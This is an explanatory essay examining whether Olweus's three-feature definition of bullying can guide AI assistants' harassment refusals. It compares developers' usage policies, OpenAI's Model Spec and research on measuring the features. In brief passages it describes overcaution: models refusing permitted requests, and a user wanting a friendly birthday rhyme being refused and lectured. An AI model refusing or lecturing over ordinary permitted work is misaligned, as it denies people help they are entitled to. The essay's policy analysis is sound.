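# Can Olweus's definition of bullying tell an AI assistant which harassment requests to refuse?

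## What did Olweus mean by bullying, and what was the definition for?

Dan Olweus was a Swedish-Norwegian psychologist at the University of Bergen who, from the 1970s on, made bullying among schoolchildren a subject of systematic research. He defined bullying as behavior in which the aggressor acts repeatedly, means to do harm, and has more power than the victim. According to Green, Furlong and Felix's handbook chapter *Defining and Measuring Bullying across the Life Course*, researchers and policymakers have adopted this definition more widely than any other.

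People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write insults, rumours and mocking captions about people they know. Some of these are harassment requests, meaning requests for content or actions that someone would use to harass a real person or group. Others are ordinary jokes, complaints or criticism. The companies that build the assistants have to distinguish between the two, and the features in Olweus's definition of bullying are an obvious candidate because they are short, familiar and backed by decades of research. But he developed them to count schoolchildren involved in bullying, so it is unclear how well they apply to requests made to an AI assistant.

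### Repetition, intent and power

The Scandinavian debate about bullying began in 1969, when the Swedish physician Peter-Paul Heinemann borrowed the word "mobbing" from the study of animal behaviour, where it describes a flock attacking a single predator. Heinemann applied it to groups of children who harassed one child, often a child with a different skin colour or a disability, and saw in it an early form of apartheid and genocide. Boge and Larsson (2018), in *Understanding Pupil Violence*, trace how Olweus changed the concept. Olweus, who had written his doctoral thesis on predicting aggression in schoolboys, studied Swedish boys aged 12 to 16 and concluded that neither the size of the school nor the victim's appearance had any influence on bullying. He attributed bullying mainly to the personalities of the children involved, and he included cases in which one pupil tormented another.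 The Norwegian criminologist Ragnar Hauge, who had explained bullying as group violence, was furious that Olweus had changed what the word meant. The new meaning had a practical advantage, because pupils can report what one or two known classmates did far more easily than they can report whether a crowd's violence was an expression of problems in modern society.

Olweus's standard wording, from his 1993 book *Bullying at School*, is that a student is bullied when "exposed, repeatedly and over time, to negative actions" by one or more other students. He quotes it in *A Profile of Bullying at School* (2003), an ASCD article for teachers. The sentence explicitly mentions only one of the three features, repetition. Intent is part of the term "negative actions", which Olweus explains as intentionally inflicting injury or discomfort on someone, or attempting to. This includes failed attempts but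 not accidents. Negative actions can be blows, words, mean faces, rumours, or deliberately shutting someone out of a group.

Olweus's definition also requires an imbalance in strength, or an asymmetrical power relationship, in which the targeted students have difficulty defending themselves. Physical strength is only one source of this imbalance. In a book excerpt published as the Anti-Bullying Centre's *What is Bullying?*, the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin add popularity, quick wit, age, race, socioeconomic status and technical skill. They include technical skill because a pupil who knows how to hide his identity online has an advantage over one who cannot work out who is posting about him.

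Suppose three older boys spend an autumn hiding a younger boy's clothes after gym, calling him names in the corridor and telling his class that he smells. He has no friends there to take his side. All three features are present: the acts go on for months, the boys mean to hurt him, and he is smaller, younger and outnumbered. Now suppose two boys of the same age and size, both well liked, fall out over a football match and fight on Monday and again on Thursday. They mean to hurt each other and they fight more than once, but this is not bullying by Olweus's definition because each can defend himself.

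Green and colleagues explain that Olweus meant the three features to separate bullying from the wider category of aggression, which also includes playful behaviour, one-time acts and fights between equals. He held to this distinction for the rest of his career. In *School bullying* (2013), a late review of the field, he strongly emphasised it, along with the matching distinction between being bullied and being a victim in some other way.

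### A definition for counting

Events in Norway in the early 1980s help explain why the distinction mattered so much. At the end of 1982, newspapers reported that three boys aged 10 to 13 had killed themselves after being bullied. The education ministry set up a working group, with Olweus in a leading role, which first wanted to know how common bullying was. Olweus was already running a study in 42 schools in Bergen and had written a questionnaire for it. According to Boge and Larsson, the ministry adopted this questionnaire for a national survey, and some 140,000 pupils took part in September 1983.

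A survey of that size needs a rule for who counts as a victim or a bully. Using his definition, Olweus reported that about 15 percent of Scandinavian pupils aged 8 to 16 were involved in bullying with some regularity. About 9 percent were victims and 6 to 7 percent bullied others, with a small overlap. The definition also let him compare years. In 2001 he and his colleagues asked about 11,000 pupils the 1983 questions and found that the share of victims had risen by roughly half, as he reports in the ASCD article. He could also test whether a national campaign against bullying had worked, and his follow-up in the Bergen schools found around 50 percent fewer reports of bullying afterward. These comparisons would mean little if "bullying" had covered playground scuffles in one year and only months of torment in another. Olweus warned that even when pupils are given a detailed definition, figures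 from different countries may not be directly comparable, because languages and public attention to bullying differ.

The questionnaire puts the definition into words that a child can use. In an English-language edition, Hazelden Foundation's *Olweus Bullying Questionnaire* (2007), pupils answer anonymously about the past two or three months. Before the questions on being bullied, they read a list of hurtful things that students do to each other, such as name-calling, exclusion, hitting and spreading false rumours. In bullying, the text explains, these things happen more than once and the student has difficulty defending himself or herself. It excludes teasing done "in a friendly and playful way", as well as arguments and fights between two students of about equal strength or power. The word "intent" does not appear. Pupils have to judge whether the teasing was mean or friendly, and mostly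 they do so as the person being teased.

They then say how often it happened, choosing among five answers: not at all, only once or twice, 2 or 3 times a month, about once a week, or several times a week. To decide which answers should count a pupil as a victim in the statistics, Solberg and Olweus (2003), in *Prevalence estimation of school bullying with the Olweus Bully/Victim Questionnaire*, compared different cut-off points and proposed "2 or 3 times a month" as the lower bound. Such an exact threshold was possible because Olweus had replaced the answer "sometimes", used in the 1983 version, with "2 or 3 times a month" in 1996, according to *Mentalizing Emotions and Social Cognition in Bullies and Victims*. *Trends in Indicators of Violence Among Adolescents in Europe and North America* reports that HBSC, an international survey of adolescent health, has used this cut-off consistently,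 including for pupils who bully others.

The cut-off is stricter than the definition printed above the questions. A boy whose classmates humiliated him twice in two months meets the printed wording, which requires only "more than just once", but he is not counted as a victim. This is reasonable for a survey meant to produce a stable estimate of regular bullying across thousands of children, but his exclusion does not mean that nothing wrong happened to him. Hinduja and Patchin say explicitly that a hurtful act that happens only once should not be ignored, although calling it bullying is inaccurate. Olweus later wrote that bullying is repeated "most often", which leaves some room for single incidents. The definition distinguishes bullying from other kinds of wrong, so a school that used it to decide what to permit would be using it for a different purpose.

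### Two later definitions

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) convened a panel in 2011 because researchers were still measuring bullying inconsistently. The CDC and the Department of Education released the panel's definition in January 2014. According to the announcement, *What is Bullying?* (2014), the definition is meant for research and surveillance, which in public health means tracking how common something is. Education Week (2014) reported that it derives largely from Olweus's work. It covers unwanted aggressive behaviour among young people who are neither siblings nor dating partners, and it changes two features of Olweus's definition.

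Olweus required repetition, but the CDC also accepts behaviour that is "highly likely to be repeated". If a girl corners a classmate once and says she will do it again tomorrow, a teacher can already call it bullying. The CDC also accepts an imbalance of power that is "observed or perceived", so a pupil who feels outmatched may qualify even if an onlooker sees two children of the same size. The CDC doesn't mention intent separately and only implies it with the word "aggressive". It doesn't require harm either, and writes only that bullying "may" inflict harm or distress.

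UNESCO and the World Anti-Bullying Forum, an international conference on the subject, went much further. Their working group agreed a new definition in Paris in June 2023, and the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024) prints it beside the established one. The new definition describes bullying as "a damaging social process" marked by an imbalance of power driven by social and institutional norms. Bullying is "often" repeated and consists of unwanted behaviour among students or school staff that harms individuals, groups or the wider school community.

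The working group's definition changes all three of Olweus's features. It places the bully's power mainly in shared norms about who belongs, including prejudices about disability and sexuality, rather than in physical strength or popularity. It leaves out intent. The committee whose recommendations the group built on had already observed that some pupils join in because of group dynamics, without wanting to harm the child concerned. Bullying is still usually repeated, but it no longer has to be, and different people may continue it by different means. According to the working group, a single intentional act offline is not necessarily bullying, though the school must still deal with it under its code of behaviour, but a single message, image or video posted online can count as bullying if others are highly likely to share it.

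The emphasis on groups and social norms brings back much of what Olweus had removed from Heinemann's idea fifty years earlier. It also makes the definition harder to use for counting cases. A ten-year-old can say how many times a month someone called her names, but she can hardly say whether institutional norms drove it. The working group seems to have accepted that drawback, and describes its definition as neither complete nor prescriptive. The looser versions are appealing for a rule about AI requests because one can at least try to predict repetition or sharing from a single item, but they lack some of the precision that made Olweus's definition attractive.

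### How an assistant comes to refuse

An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of a request. A refusal depends on several layers of work by the developer, who could use a definition of harassment in any of them.

One layer is the usage policy, the developer's rules on what people may do with its systems. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, whether through its own apps or another business's service. Its stated aim is to prevent uses that create or contribute to real-world harm. The company can enforce these rules by banning accounts. It banned 1.45 million between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a total that covers violations of every kind.

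A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, instead addresses how the model itself should respond. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change. For instance, a user who asks the assistant to "roast" him should generally get his roast despite a default against abuse. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

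Developers have to train a model to follow the rules they publish, broadly by showing it examples of good responses and scoring its own attempts. This makes the responses they favour more likely, but not certain. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, because training may lag behind a change in the text, may accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and cannot cover every situation that real users produce. A model can therefore fulfil a request that the rules forbid, or decline one that they permit (called over-refusal).

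Many developers also run a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text or images by category of harm. It may check the user's message before the assistant answers, or the answer before the user sees it. If the score for a category such as harassment is high enough, the system can block the exchange or flag it for review. People have to specify what counts as harassment, usually by labelling many examples, and a vague definition makes those labels inconsistent.

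### Judging a request before anything has happened

In September, before anyone has touched the clothes of the younger boy in the gym, one of the older boys asks an assistant for a funny rhyme about how the younger boy smells. The assistant has a name, a sentence or two, and perhaps some earlier conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision of the Model Spec adds a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to interpret people's intentions. Often, though, there is little context to use. OpenAI says an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

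A researcher who surveys the school at Christmas has far more information than the assistant. By then the relationship has a history of several months, and the boy can report how often the incidents happened, whether they were friendly, and whether he could defend himself. The assistant hears only from the person who may be about to start the harassment and has every reason to call it a joke. The target is absent and may not know about the conversation. An all-three rule, which counts a request as harassment only if repetition, intent and power imbalance are all present, would require the assistant to establish facts that do not yet exist in September.

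Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. If one pupil among 140,000 misreads a question, the survey percentage barely changes. If the assistant misjudges the rhyme, either the boy hears it in the corridor the next morning, or a user who wanted a silly verse for a good friend's birthday card is refused and probably lectured.

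## How do AI developers define harassment now?

AI developers mostly do not define harassment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid people to use their AI systems for it, but none of them requires repetition or an imbalance of power. They list harassment alongside related terms, such as intimidation, bullying or defamation, and leave whoever applies the rule to decide what the word covers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI refers to Olweus in its usage policy. Because these rules do not require repetition, the older boy who wants a rhyme about how his classmate smells could break them with his first request, months before a survey would count anybody as a victim.

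AI developers' wording on harassment appears in several kinds of document. Anthropic's Usage Policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) set out what people may not do with the companies' systems. OpenAI's policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Google's dates from March 2023, and Google may have changed it since. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for programmers, describes the categories of its moderation classifier. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a rule on abuse that applies to the model itself. The last row of the table, included for contrast, comes from Adobe's *Harmful Content*, a rule for people who post and comment on Adobe's platform.

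| Text | Repetition | Intent | Power imbalance | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Not required | Not required for shaming or bullying; required for unmasking or locating someone | Not required | "Individuals"; for coordinated harassment, an individual or a group |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Not required | Not mentioned | Not required | Not specified |
| Google, policy of March 2023 | Not required | Partly: "to intimidate, abuse or insult" | Not required | "Others" |
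| OpenAI, moderation category | Not required | Not required | Not required | "Any target", including groups |
| OpenAI, abuse rule of October 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Individuals |
| Adobe, platform rule | Required by the definition, though one severe violation may be enough | Not required | Not required | An individual or group |

### What users may not do

Anthropic prohibits using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", under a heading about cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. A person can do nearly all of these things in a single act, such as humiliating someone with one photograph or intimidating them with one message. Repetition, which Olweus's definition requires, would matter only for "bully" and perhaps "harass". Even there it matters little, because a user who requests a single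 cruel poem about someone is still using the product to humiliate them, whether or not one poem counts as bullying.

Other clauses ban particular methods. Anthropic forbids coordinating the harassment of "an individual or group", making or threatening to share intimate images of people without their consent, and shaming or ranking people's bodies by size or shape. The clause on coordination comes closest to Olweus's third feature, an imbalance of power, because ten classmates recruited to mock one boy outnumber him. But the clause applies whether or not the target can defend himself, so it also covers a campaign of harassment against a cabinet minister.

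Anthropic is more exact about intent. It bars people from unmasking or locating someone, or compiling a dossier on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Old friends, journalists and debt collectors all look people up, so a rule about this has to depend on purpose. Shaming someone is less often innocent, and Anthropic's rule against it doesn't mention purpose. This suggests that a rule needs to mention intent mainly when the same content could just as well serve a harmless end. The rhyme is awkward because it falls between these two cases. It is insulting on its face, but friends often write such things for one another.

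OpenAI's rule is shorter. It bans the use of its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and doesn't define any of the four. This lets the company act against kinds of abuse it hadn't thought of when it wrote the policy, but it also leaves users unsure what is banned. A tenant who wants a savage poem about her landlord for the residents' newsletter can't tell from those words whether the poem would be criticism or harassment. If OpenAI suspends her account, she can appeal, but she has no definition to cite.

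In its 2023 policy, Google prohibited "facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse or insult others". Of the three usage policies, this one comes closest to stating what a person must intend, but the intention it requires is easy to meet. Olweus required an intention to inflict injury or discomfort, while for Google an intention to insult was enough, and people insult each other in jest, in politics and at football matches. The policy covered only insults made through harassment or bullying, but Google defined neither term, so the stated purpose narrows the rule less than it first appears to.

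None of the three weighs the user's power against the target's. Instead, they give fixed protections to people they regard as vulnerable. OpenAI's section on under-18s rules out shaming or stigmatising "the body type or appearance of minors", and elsewhere the company forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic prohibits discriminatory behaviour based on protected attributes such as race, religion, disability and caste. A fixed list is far easier to apply than a judgement about who could defend himself against whom, because a request will often make clear that the target is a schoolchild. But the list sometimes protects the stronger person. A 17-year-old gets the special protection even when he has a large online following and is mocking a shy teacher.

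### What the moderation classifier labels

OpenAI's moderation classifier assesses content but not what people go on to do with it. A developer sends it a passage or an image, and it returns a yes-or-no flag and a numerical score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI describes harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". A separate category covers threatening harassment, which also includes violence or serious harm. The first definition is circular, since a reader who doesn't know what harassment is won't know what harassing language is either. Presumably the people who labelled OpenAI's examples had fuller instructions.

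The description is at least clear that anybody can be a target. OpenAI's separate hate category covers content that attacks people for one of eight listed attributes, including religion, race and caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. A rant that calls all chess players vermin is therefore harassment, even though it singles nobody out, no chess player has received it, and it would be hard to find an imbalance of power in either direction. Olweus's definition, by contrast, requires somebody to be on the receiving end.

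The harassment score applies only to text. Images can get scores for violence, sexual content or self-harm, but not harassment, so this category would miss a doctored photograph of the boy with flies around his head, though it might catch the rhyme. OpenAI also has a category for self-harm intent, which covers speakers who say they intend to hurt themselves, but no equivalent for speakers who intend to hurt a classmate. If two boys' rhymes are identical, but one is for a friend's birthday card and the other is for the corridor outside the gym, the classifier has no basis for scoring them differently unless the developer sends it more of the conversation.

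### The Model Spec's rule on abuse

The instructions for the model itself are more detailed. The October 2025 Model Spec labels the firmest of its hard rules "root-level" and the defaults that give way only to an explicit request "user-level". Surprisingly, the rule headed "Don't engage in abuse" is user-level. The assistant should not harass individuals or be gratuitously abusive or negative toward them unless someone has "explicitly instructed" it to and the context breaks no other principle, such as the one on hateful content.

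OpenAI's examples suggest what it mainly had in mind. In one, a user says he hates a coworker who types slowly. The assistant should sympathise without adding a sarcastic line about the coworker hunting for the keys, which would be gratuitous because the user didn't ask for an insult. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the assistant should joke about his height and hairline. In a third, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn with the condition "no parents", and the assistant should write it.

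OpenAI's root-level rule on hateful content protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. When the Brooklyn advertiser wants "no white people" instead of "no parents", the assistant should leave the condition out and draft the rest. It should also decline to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. White people and Christians are both majorities in the United States, so the rule evidently protects these characteristics regardless of which group has more power. Olweus's third feature, an imbalance of power, depends instead on the particular people involved.

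The example closest to school bullying appears under the same root-level rule. A user who likes to taunt a schoolmate for being gay is running out of ideas and wants help. The assistant should refuse to write taunts about someone's identity and offer to think of ways to get laughs that put nobody down. The request closely fits Olweus's definition. The user comes close to admitting intent by saying he enjoys the taunting, and he has done it often enough to run out of ideas. Only the imbalance of power has to be guessed. But OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is that the taunts would be about the schoolmate's identity, not that the request shows intent, repetition or an imbalance of power.

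Suppose the user likes to taunt the same schoolmate for being fat. Weight is not among the characteristics the Spec names. The list ends in "etc.", so one could argue for adding it, but OpenAI put the professor's height and baldness under a heading about non-protected characteristics, and weight seems no different. That leaves the abuse rule, but a request for taunts is an explicit instruction to be abusive, so on a literal reading the rule's exception applies and the assistant should help.

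OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted this. The exception makes sense for the professor because he is asking for insults to himself and can stop whenever he likes, whereas the fat schoolmate hasn't asked for any. But the rule's wording does not distinguish between a user who asks for abuse of himself and one who asks for abuse of somebody else. The examples don't help either, since the roast is the only one in which anybody asks the assistant to be abusive.

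A model could still refuse under the Spec's root-level rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. Under this rule, the assistant should refuse once a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in a different context. Whether the rule covers taunting depends on how broadly one reads "illicit". OpenAI's example is someone building a bomb, whereas much cruelty between children breaks a school's rules but no law. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) adds principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, but these would not apply to an adult who wanted to taunt a fat colleague. A model may also have learned to refuse such requests from other parts of its training, whatever a literal reading of the Spec implies.

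OpenAI's usage policies forbid the taunts about weight, as harassment and probably also as shaming a minor's body. OpenAI therefore prohibits people from using its model in this way but, on a literal reading of the Spec, instructs the model to comply. OpenAI explains in the Spec that the two documents need not match, because some prohibited uses, such as spam and scams, concern what happens to content after the model has produced it. Those uses are hard to address through the model's behaviour, so OpenAI handles them mainly at the level of the whole system. This argument suits spam, because a single spam email can look like an ordinary sales email when the model writes it. It suits the taunts much less well, because this user has said what they are for.

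Under the Spec, if a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the content, the assistant should typically assume the best and comply. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI's example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. The assistant should refuse a user who says he wants the figure so he can buy enough explosive, but give the formula to a user who simply asks for the volume. Asking the second user whether he means to build the bomb counts as a violation. In effect, intent matters when the user volunteers it. Applied to harassment, this would mean giving the benefit of the doubt to a boy who asks for a funny rhyme about a classmate, unless he adds that he wants the classmate to cry.

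The Spec also makes an exception for limited requests to translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies. The assistant should comply even if the result would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the text gains little that is dangerous from a new version, and that other tools can do the same job. This is persuasive for one of its examples, a question in German about buying cannabis, but less persuasive for insults, if OpenAI means the exception to cover them. A man who asks the assistant to translate a cruel message into the language his colleague speaks at home already has the insult, but she may not understand it until it is translated.

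### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026 and may have reworded the abuse rule or dropped its examples, so the details above describe the 2025 version. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The structure that produces the problem remains, because users can still explicitly override user-level principles. If the abuse rule is still one of those principles and still has its exception, the new version treats taunts about weight the same way as the old one.

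Some of the new material gives a model better reasons to refuse. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI added a default about following relevant social norms, and it explains the value of care partly as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people clearly include a schoolmate whom someone is about to taunt. But OpenAI also removed a section on loving humanity as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that the section was never a matter of style.

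Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will later think as the user's decision. Some harassment requests must come from people in this state, and cautioning them, then letting them choose, is an alternative to both refusing and complying. This helps the sender more than the recipient, who still gets the email if the sender stays angry.

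Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several reasons support the same answer. The example of the taunts in the 2025 version has the same problem. The schoolmate is gay, the user is cruel and the cruelty is habitual, all of which are reasons to refuse, and OpenAI's reply relies on the schoolmate being gay. An example about weight, or about a boy who smells, would have shown what the company wants its models to do about bullying itself.

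### Why a platform can ask for repetition

Unlike the AI developers, Adobe defines harassment. Its definition covers online behaviour that a reasonable person or group would experience as bullying because of "targeted and repeated personal attacks". Its definition of cyberbullying also requires repeated messages. Adobe therefore requires repetition, the first feature of Olweus's definition, but not intent or an imbalance of power. Instead of intent, it considers how a reasonable person on the receiving end would react, so its staff don't have to guess what a commenter meant to do.

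Even Adobe is not consistent about repetition. Its explanation of what counts as a violation refers to "targeted, severe, or multiple" violations, so a single severe one can count. Its examples are repeated derogatory comments or unwanted advances on another user's project, getting round a block to send unwanted messages, and inciting others to attack someone, which could take only one post.

Adobe can build repetition into its definition because the attacks take place on its own service. When a user reports a commenter, an investigator can look at the project and may find six derogatory remarks from the same account over three weeks. If the user had blocked the commenter, who then wrote from a second account, those messages can't be mistaken for banter between friends. Adobe also knows that the remarks were unwelcome because the recipient complained. Olweus's questionnaire collected much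 the same facts from pupils. A platform can also wait to some extent before acting, since it can still remove the first comment after the sixth has arrived. Adobe's penalties rise from a warning for repeated violations to a possible suspension. But waiting means that the user has to put up with the first few remarks.

An assistant asked for the rhyme has no history or complaint to go on. It shouldn't wait for either, because it can't take the rhyme back once the user has copied it, and refusing the sixth request does nothing about the first five.

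The company that runs the assistant is somewhat better placed, because it may be able to look across an account's conversations. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its products and can warn users or restrict or end their access. Such a team could notice thirty requests for insulting messages about the same woman. It could reasonably want to see a pattern before closing an account, even if the model should have refused the first request. But the team would not know which messages the user had sent, or what the woman thought of them, unless somebody told it.

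Anthropic does require persistence in one clause. The list that bans humiliating individuals also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A programmer who swears at Claude when the code fails does not break this rule, which covers only prolonged and pointless cruelty. Anthropic does not explain the wording there, but it may take one insult to a person more seriously than one insult to a model. A developer can easily apply a test of duration here because all of the abuse takes place in the conversation. When a request is about a classmate, the conversation contains the request for the rhyme but not what the boys do with it.

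## How well do the three features work when researchers measure them?

The three features identify fairly well which young people suffer most from aggression, but they work poorly as labels for single messages. In surveys, pupils who report all the features are worse off on average than other victims. People asked to find the same features in social media posts often disagree, especially about power, and very few posts could meet all three.

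### Do the features mark out worse harm?

*Differentiating youth who are bullied from other victims of peer-aggression* (Ybarra, Espelage and Mitchell, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that the features work well. It analyses an online survey of 3,777 Americans aged 13 to 18, about 60 percent of whom reported some bullying or harassment in the past year. These victims also reported whether the other person had more power or strength than they did, and whether it happened repeatedly. Among those who reported neither, 6 percent said the bullying or harassment interfered with their schoolwork somewhat or a lot. The share was 10 percent for those who reported only a power imbalance and 14 to 26 percent for those who reported only repetition, depending on how often it happened. Among those who reported both, it was 40 to 50 percent, a larger increase than the two separate increases combined.

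Depression followed a similar pattern. Victims of a more powerful person who attacked them at least monthly had 2.61 times non-victims' odds of major depressive symptoms, after adjustment for things like family relationships and income. No other group of victims differed clearly from non-victims on this measure.

A rule that required both a power imbalance and at least monthly attacks would still miss a great deal of harm. Of the victims who reported both, 65 percent were very or extremely upset, compared with 21 percent of those who reported neither. But the group that reported neither was larger, and there were several groups in between. Multiplying each group's size by its rate suggests that about half of all the very or extremely upset victims lacked at least one of the two features.

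Kaufman, Huitsing and Veenstra (2020) asked about intent, which Ybarra and colleagues did not. Their study, *Refining victims’ self-reports on bullying*, covered 1,738 Dutch pupils with an average age of 10.6. They asked victims how often each bully acted, how harmful it felt, whether the bully was stronger or more popular, and whether the bully acted on purpose, for instance to look cool or take revenge. The 82 victims who reported all four characteristics had worse emotional adjustment than the 191 who did not, with a standardised coefficient of −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. They were also less popular (−0.22) and had fewer friends (−0.14). Frequency, power imbalance and purpose each predicted worse emotional adjustment when the researchers held the others constant.

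The other 191 victims also had clearly worse emotional adjustment than pupils who weren't victims (−0.38). Olweus's definition therefore identifies the victims who were harmed more, but it leaves out others who were also harmed.

Two further studies had similar findings. Malecki, Demaray and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency, Power Differential, and Intentionality and the Relationship to Anxiety, Depression*, found that intent and power predicted victims' anxiety, depression and self-esteem beyond what frequency alone predicted. Margaret McGugan's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, also called *What is Bullying?* (2015), used reports from classmates. She found that the features overlapped heavily and predicted more severe problems but not different kinds of problems. She concluded that repetition, intent and power imbalance are better understood as indicators of bullying than as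 requirements for it. An assistant that used them as requirements would have to allow any request that lacked one. If it used them as indicators, it would become more suspicious of a request when it found one of them, but wouldn't have to allow the request because another was missing.

These results are all correlations. A pupil who is already depressed may see everyone else as stronger, so his distress could partly explain the power imbalance he reports. Finkelhor, Shattuck and colleagues (2016), in *A Behaviorally Specific, Empirical Alternative to Bullying*, raise this problem and doubt that anyone can measure power imbalance reliably after the event.

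They also tested how well young people apply the definition. In telephone interviews with 1,949 Americans aged 10 to 17, they read out a shortened version of Olweus's wording and asked whether this had happened at school in the past year. About 22 percent said yes, but only 34 percent of that group confirmed both power and repetition when asked about each separately. Kaufman and colleagues got a similar result in the Netherlands, where 43 percent of the pupils whom Olweus's questionnaire classified as victims reported all four characteristics. Pupils seem to answer according to what they already mean by bullying, even after they are given the definition. *Understanding and defining bullying*, a study of adolescents' own views, notes that children rarely mention intent, repetition or power imbalance when they define the word themselves.

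The question also missed 48 percent of those injured by another young person and 56 percent of victims of sexual harassment or assault. Finkelhor and colleagues suspect that the victims had other names for these events, such as assault. Their alternative measure counts anyone who reports at least one of six aggravating elements: injury, a weapon, sexual content, bias, several attackers, or several kinds of victimisation. It explained 19 percent of the variation in distress, compared with 12 percent for the Olweus question.

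This is weaker evidence against Olweus's definition than it appears, because having several attackers usually means a power imbalance, and several kinds of victimisation usually mean repetition. But the other elements describe how bad a single episode was, which his definition leaves out. Two of them, sexual content and bias, are often visible in the wording of a request to an AI assistant, while the same request may contain no evidence of repetition or a power imbalance.

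### Finding the features in messages

Pupils in these surveys described their own lives. Judging a stranger's message is harder and closer to the assistant's task. In the most direct test, Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) asked people to look for each of Olweus's features separately in Twitter posts, and reported the results in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*.

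Ziems and colleagues began with 1.3 million tweets and kept the original English ones that mentioned another user. An existing classifier then picked out 9,803 that seemed aggressive. Only 6,897 of these were still available when labelling began, because Twitter or its users had removed the others or Twitter had locked or suspended the accounts. The missing tweets probably included some of the worst. Three people labelled each remaining tweet through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after answering at least six of seven quiz questions correctly. They saw the whole thread and up to 15 other recent messages from the tweet's author to the people in it. The researchers took the majority answer for each label and discarded tweets whose thread was missing or whose target nobody could identify, which left 5,537.

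The labellers worked from these definitions:

- Repetition meant that the target had received at least two aggressive messages, from the author or from anyone else in the visible thread.
- Harmful intent meant that the author designed the tweet to distress the target or damage the target's public image, and that the target did not respond agreeably, as one would to a joke.
- A power imbalance could come from authority, social advantage or the support of peers. Celebrities counted as more powerful than ordinary users, and minorities as less powerful. Labellers chose "equal" unless there was strong evidence that one side had more power.

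They also labelled aggressive language, whatever the author meant by it, and whether other users had liked, shared or answered the author's messages.

The definition of intent relies on the target's reply. In one training example, a tweet looks like plain abuse, and only the rest of the thread shows that it is part of a joking exchange between friends. An assistant asked to write such a message would have to decide whether to refuse before the friend had replied.

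Even when they could see the thread, the labellers agreed poorly. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 for harmful intent, 0.18 for repetition and 0.10 for whether the author had more power. Kappa for power was low even though the labellers usually gave the same answer. Nearly all of them marked nearly every author as not more powerful, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance, and they seldom picked the same exceptions. The result for repetition is more surprising, since checking for two aggressive messages sounds easy, but the labellers first had to decide which messages were aggressive, and kappa for that was only 0.23.

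Ziems and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to predict each label. One used only the text of the tweet. A combined model added information about the accounts, their past messages to each other and the rest of the thread. The researchers scored both with F1, which is high only when both precision (the share of flagged messages that have the feature) and recall (the share of messages with the feature that the model finds) are high. The last column of the table shows the F1 of a model that flags every message, calculated from the shares in the first column.

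| Label | Share of messages | Kappa | F1, text only | F1, combined | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 74.8% | 0.23 | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 | 9.4% | 28.7% | 12.4% |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 | 46.7% | 53.8% | 27.7% |
| More powerful author | 3.1% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The text-only model scored high on aggression, but flagging every message would have scored slightly higher, because three quarters of the messages were aggressive. The model also did worse than flagging everything on repetition and power. Intent is the only label in the table on which it did clearly better.

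The extra information helped most with repetition and power, though from a very low base. When the combined model flagged a sender as more powerful than the target, it was right 17 percent of the time, and it found only 12 percent of the more powerful senders. It was much better at recognising a more powerful target, with an F1 of about 74 percent, largely because celebrities have many followers. Past contact between the accounts was informative about intent. People who sent harmful messages tended to have written to the target often and received few messages back. Aggressive messages were less often harmful when the two people posted about similar things. An assistant usually has no access to any of this information about the accounts.

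### What an all-three rule would leave

Of the 5,537 tweets, about 365 involved repetition, 891 harmful intent and 172 a more powerful author. If Twitter had removed only the tweets that met all three of Olweus's criteria, it would have removed at most 172, or 3.1 percent, and that many only if all 172 were also repeated and meant to harm. It would have left up at least 719 of the 891 tweets that the labellers thought were meant to harm, or about four in five.

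Ziems and colleagues do not report how many tweets had all three features, but the number was probably far below 172. If the features were independent, the share with all three would be 0.066 × 0.161 × 0.031, or about 0.03 percent, which is two tweets. The features very likely occur together more often than that, because a crowd that piles on to one person produces repetition and a power imbalance at once.

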